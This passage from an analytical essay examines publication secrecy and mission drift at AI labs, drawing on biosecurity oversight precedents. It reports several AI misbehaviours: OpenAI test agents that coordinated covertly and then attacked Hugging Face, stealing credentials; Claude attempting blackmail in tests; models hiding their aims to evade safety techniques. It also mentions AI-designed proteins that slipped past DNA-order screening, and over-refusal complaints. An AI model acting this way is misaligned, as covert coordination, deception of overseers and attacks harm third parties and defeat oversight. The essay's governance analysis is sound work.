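Such low numbers could mean that dangerous research is rare, that the rules were too narrow to catch it, or that scientists avoided proposing it. We cannot tell which is true from the number of reviews alone. A second team could help by examining a random sample of unflagged projects.

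Broader rules halted many more projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the new policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert who helped write the paper by Lewis and colleagues, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

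A narrow list would have missed mousepox, while the broad definition has stopped work that probably poses little danger. The broad definition is better for catching accidents, but only if reviewers can clear harmless projects quickly. The new body is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but the suspended tuberculosis projects have already waited much longer.

### Withholding data and sharing it with a few

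In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, an extremely powerful poison, and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They persuaded a journal to publish without the genetic sequence, which could have helped someone make the toxin. Withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment and delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than reported. When others finally got samples, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the first team had thought, and their results on antitoxins contradicted the original ones.

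Microsoft researchers and their partners handled publication better with a paper in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. The researchers showed that AI design tools could disguise harmful proteins well enough to get past some of these checks. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Before publishing, they helped the software's makers improve most of the programs. The improved versions caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

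The paper explains the weakness, but a nonprofit called IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, keeps the sensitive data and code, which it sorts into tiers by how dangerous they are. Applicants have to say who they are and why they need the material, and biosecurity experts review each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement limiting what they can do with it. Microsoft funded IBBIS to run the system long-term, and the terms allow for releasing material that is no longer dangerous.

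This avoided the main problems of 2012. The researchers had arranged access before they published, so the journal did not have to rely on a government promise. Because a nonprofit held the data, no agency had to classify it or create a new office. The people who most needed the data were easier to identify, because far fewer organisations screen DNA orders than monitor bird flu.

Tiered access does not stop rediscovery. The design tools are widely available, so a capable group that reads the paper could repeat the search without asking IBBIS for anything. The system does give defenders a head start, which was useful here because there were software updates to distribute, while bird flu researchers had no comparable fix.

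### What an AI lab could copy

An AI lab could set up an arrangement like Microsoft's before it needs one, by choosing an outside organisation to hold dangerous results, agreeing on who may apply, and paying the costs in advance. For example, this would suit a set of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards, because other labs need the prompts to test their own models and the public does not. It would work less well for a simple training method, since an approved reader could reveal the method in a single sentence.

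The lab could also adapt the 24-hour rule to require a pause instead of a complete stop. A team that saw an unexpected jump in a dangerous ability would tell a named reviewer within a day and wait for approval before trying to increase the ability further. Tests of how dangerous the ability was could continue under tighter security.

Random audits would help to catch results that nobody reports. The 2026 policy lets the new body audit up to 25% of the declarations in which scientists say that a proposal raises no concern. If auditors chose a quarter at random and never missed a false one, someone who made a single false declaration would have a 75% chance of escaping. The chance of escaping after four would be

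0.75^4 = 32%.

An outside auditor could check a lab's decisions in the same way. This would catch honest mistakes as well as lies, which matters because a safety team may not recognise that its finding is dangerous.

The penalties are much harder to copy because they depend on public money. A university biologist who loses federal grants for five years may have to close the laboratory, but an AI company gets its money from customers and investors. The 2026 policy acknowledges that Congress would have to act to stop dangerous research by organisations that do not receive federal funding. It also does not restrict most purely computational research, although the White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology. A government could make similar rules a condition of its AI contracts, but a company could avoid them by giving up those contracts.

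Journals also have less influence over AI companies. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish in *Science* and *Nature*, so the editors could insist on conditions, but a company can post a result on its own website.

Biologists build their careers on published papers, so reviewers mainly have to restrain people who want to publish. An AI company, however, often has commercial reasons for secrecy, so its reviewers should have to justify withholding a result as well as releasing one, and reconsider the decision on a fixed date.

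## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety missions inside commercial companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both started out doing research, and their founders said they wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity. Both now sell AI to millions of people. If income changes what a safety-focused lab does with its findings, the change should be visible at these two companies. Both keep their most valuable methods secret and have loosened some of their safety promises, but it is much harder to show that money was the reason.

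### OpenAI becomes less open

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to The Fletcher School, its original purpose was to benefit society by making its findings public and free of royalties. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

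A fall in publishing is weak evidence of mission drift, because OpenAI predicted the fall before it had much to sell. Its prediction about safety research is a better test, because a lab that hides capability findings to protect people has more reason to share its safety findings than a lab that is protecting its income.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to pay for computing power. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and had invested a total of more than $13 billion by 2024. Its share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment, and it got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

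In 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 and how it was trained, but did not release the training data, the training code or, at first, the full model's weights. It published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020 but sold access to the model instead of releasing the weights. It added InstructGPT to its paid service in January 2022 and published the full paper in March. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2, leaving the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 report. It released open-weight models again in August 2025, but they were weaker than the ones it sold.

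Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 could treat the money as debt unless it converted to a more ordinary company. In October 2025 its profit-making arm became a public-benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as profit. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director.

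OpenAI's conversion removed the cap on profits. In return, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) has tracked. The most important requires directors to consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. OpenAI must also report each year on its progress towards the mission, but none of the concessions the group describes requires the company to publish research.

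### Anthropic from the first Claude to the share listing

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, started the company in 2021 to build AI systems that people could understand and control. They thought safety researchers needed to work with the most capable models.

In spring 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. The company explained that month that it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up AI progress by showing what the model could do. It said the gap between Claude and other public models had since narrowed.

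Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot in 2022 is probably the clearest case of either company giving up income to avoid a race. But Anthropic gave its reasons afterwards, and nobody knew at the time how much a chatbot would earn. The delay also did little to prevent a race, because OpenAI's release started one.

Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of the board. This corporate structure does not seem to have changed Anthropic's practice of publishing safety research and keeping capability research private.

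Anthropic's safety policy has changed more. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that reached a dangerous threshold unless it could be confident of the safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, quoted in The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

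Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called the public stock offering the largest ever.

By then, AI's ability to speed up AI research had become central to Anthropic's business. The company's safety policy treats AI that greatly speeds up this research as a danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if this fails. Anthropic therefore has a strong financial reason to use an ability that its own policy warns about, though it did not discover that ability by accident.

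### Testing the claim of mission drift

Mission drift would be easiest to measure by the share of staff, money or computing power that goes to safety, but neither company regularly publishes such a figure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI smarter than people. It dissolved the team leading that research less than a year later, and unnamed sources told Fortune that the team had never received that much. A published share would also depend on what the company counted as safety. Training on human feedback would count, and much ordinary product work could too.

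Changes to written promises are easier to check. Anthropic dropped its pledge, and OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that lets it loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Fortune (2025) quotes critics who saw this as a race to the bottom. Both changes make it easier to keep up with competitors, as we would expect if the companies were drifting from their missions. However, both companies made the changes openly, and a promise may achieve little if only one company keeps it.

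Another widely reported change is that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form (Fortune, 2026). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, is essentially the mission in the 2018 charter. The charter promised safety research in a separate section.

Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI let only trusted testers use Astra's hacking abilities. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that nobody there had resisted.

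Anthropic loosened some safeguards before its listing, after customers complained that its models refused too many legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that the safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. That may be an improvement if the blocked questions were harmless. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests now get through, which the percentages do not measure.

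OpenAI's worst incident of 2026 is more troubling because it involved an unexpected ability. In May, a team there noticed that AI agents running separate tests were communicating through an improvised message board, but nobody understood what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that testing could continue. The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code.

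Not For Private Gain, which compiled this account from OpenAI's disclosures, calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, and Anthropic and Meta had less serious incidents of the same kind. But a rule like the one biologists now face, which requires them to stop and report an unexpected result within 24 hours, might have brought the message board to a senior reviewer's attention in May. There is no public record of whether the safety committee knew about it.

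Even a complete record would not settle what caused these changes. One test would be to compare OpenAI and Anthropic with similar labs that never sold anything, but no such lab builds leading models. MIRI sold nothing and also became secretive. Google DeepMind can't serve as the comparison because it has belonged to a large company since 2014. As the labs' income grew, their models also became more dangerous and their rivals stronger, and either change could explain why the labs published less.

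The evidence fits a limited form of drift. Both companies have weakened the promises that would have hurt their ability to compete the most, while still making some cautious decisions about particular models. The evidence of drift in universities was mostly about which projects scientists chose, and AI companies' public records barely cover how their researchers make that choice.

### Whether safety research needs a leading company

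OpenAI and Anthropic argue that an organisation has to build powerful models to make them safe. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, because policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". Leading models cost billions of dollars, and a company can raise that only if investors expect a return. Anthropic adds that a responsible developer that stopped building them would lose its ability to do safety research.

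Good evidence supports part of this. Techniques such as debate needed much larger models than Paul Christiano had expected. Nobody could have studied how Mythos attacks software before a model with those abilities existed.

Critics argue that each safety-focused company adds another competitor to the race. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote that companies' interests in safety differ from the public's, and that companies cut corners partly because they cannot credibly verify each other's safety. He also said that regulation could help (Fortune, 2024).

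A company that says it must stay at the front to do safety research can also use that argument to justify almost any step that keeps it there, including steps it once promised not to take. To be persuasive, the company would have to say in advance which safety studies it needs a leading model for, and then publish the results.

Researchers also have other ways to study powerful models. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested leading models without building any, although they depend on developers for access. Anyone with enough computing power can study an open-weight model that would have been close to the best half a year earlier. That delay is too long to catch a danger in a leading model before its release. But for slower work, such as understanding how models represent goals, open-weight models make the case for owning a leading company much weaker than it was in 2018.

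### Commercial secrecy and safety secrecy

Labs withhold the same information, such as training methods and measurements of what works, whether they fear misuse or competition. OpenAI gave both reasons for leaving such details out of its GPT-4 report. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the bigger reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. Insiders rarely say publicly which motive matters more, and outsiders cannot tell from what a report omits.

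In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company was especially wary of papers that could help competitors or make Gemini, its main model, look worse than rival models. One said the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out".

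A lead in AI tends to last about six months, so a six-month delay in publishing protects most of a method's commercial value, whether or not anyone is worried about misuse. If the method improves safety, rivals may train and release another model without it during the delay. The report relied heavily on former employees, who may be more critical than those who stayed, but safety concerns alone don't easily explain a delay for papers of strategic value.

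Labs may also hold back safety research that would help everyone. A company might want to advertise a better safeguard as its own, or avoid publishing a finding that would bring bad publicity or attract regulators. But much of the work probably goes unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks and the researchers have moved on to the next model. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that it should release more.

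Some safety research should stay private for a while, such as a new way to defeat the safeguards on every public model. The most informative test of whether a lab cares mainly about safety or sales is whether it publishes results that would help other labs but embarrass itself. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude tried to blackmail people, and drew hostile headlines. Publishing them counts in the company's favour, but less than it might, because warning about its own technology has been part of its brand. The State of AI calls such warnings commercially useful.

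In a hypothetical example, a safety-minded lab publishes 80% of its embarrassing but useful results, and a profit-minded lab publishes 20%. If each has ten such results, the safety-minded lab would publish eight on average and the profit-minded lab two. But a profit-minded lab with 40 such results would also publish eight on average. Outsiders see only the papers, so they could not tell it from the safety-minded lab unless someone counted the unpublished results.

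Public warnings are just as ambiguous. Before Anthropic's listing, both companies' chief executives called for regulation and independent testing. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms such as AI in warfare. OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a warning, but OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

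### What a listed lab has to disclose

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing its business and the main risks to investors. Shareholders can sue if the prospectus contains a material falsehood or misleads by leaving out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect. A 1% chance of an accident that destroys a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $15 billion, so even an unlikely disaster can be material.

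Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to the public. Its risk section covers harm to other people only if that harm could also hurt the company, for example through lawsuits or new laws. Meta used 15,600 words for the same section of its prospectus, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length of Anthropic's section is not good evidence of candour, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned about, which gives its lawyers every reason to warn about everything.

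*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine that work. Anthropic also said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

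The filings also revealed something Anthropic does not seem to have announced elsewhere. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the company can meet the threshold by observing the doubling or by expecting it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus:

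- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred, which may explain the change on 2 November. If so, Anthropic made a useful admission within a week because of securities law. Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

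But the filing did not name the future models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expected. The company's forecasts were among the evidence it had kept METR from publishing. Investors learned that Anthropic had exceeded a limit it had set for itself, but they could not check the reasoning.

A listed company must file regular reports and promptly announce certain events. For example, if it suffers a serious cyberattack, it must report the attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. A dangerous new ability in a model is not one of the listed events. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled that a company's silence does not break the main rule against securities fraud unless it makes something the company said misleading. A listed lab can therefore keep most capability findings secret if it does not mislead investors about them, and it does not have to reveal a training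 method merely because the method works.

### Safeguards against drift

Both companies have tried independent boards. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He returned within days after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had fired him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, but the episode still showed that it is hard for a board to use its legal power when staff and investors both oppose it.

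OpenAI's safety committee has a narrower job and may be more effective. Before the restructuring, it could already delay releases under company policy (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement with the attorneys general made that power harder to remove, and the committee can now stop a model even if it meets the company's own safety standards. However, its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only exception until September 2026, when Christiano joined the foundation's board with no vote on the company's.

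Anthropic's trust can choose four of the seven directors. But the founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three, and Mowshowitz notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from shareholder pressure. They probably will, but they also make the company's mission depend heavily on the seven founders, who would gain enormously from the company's success. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that choosing the trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the same applies to relying on the founders.

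Laws that require companies to publish safety results are newer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. OpenAI supports this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois.

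Such a law can make a company more careful about what it promises. OpenAI wrote a separate framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, and Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the voluntary one. For example, it leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. OpenAI faces penalties for breaking the new framework but not the old one. These laws also cover risks and incidents rather than research, so no lab has to publish a better method for detecting deception. A duty to publish every safety method would be hard to write, since some methods also make models more capable.

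Outside review of decisions to withhold information has barely begun. METR did not rule on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports, but this would not cover research papers that never reach a report. A reviewer could instead examine a random sample of unpublished safety results each year and publish the share it would have released. This would supply the missing count of private results without revealing any of them. It would cost little compared with training a model, and no leading lab is known to have tried it.

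Nobody seems to have tried limiting a lab's income from incidental findings either. The nearest thing was OpenAI's cap on profits, but it applied to investors' total returns, whatever the source. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its first $1 billion, so it could have received $100 billion before the cap had any effect. Investors then made removing the cap a condition of new funding, as OpenAI's value was rising towards the point where the cap might matter.

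A cap on income from one finding would be harder to apply. Human feedback helped make ChatGPT popular, but no accountant could say how much of the subscription income came from it. The cap could work for a method that a lab licenses to others, because the fees appear separately in its accounts. A lab that uses the method in its own products has no separate income to limit, so the cap would not limit the companies that earn the most from their discoveries.
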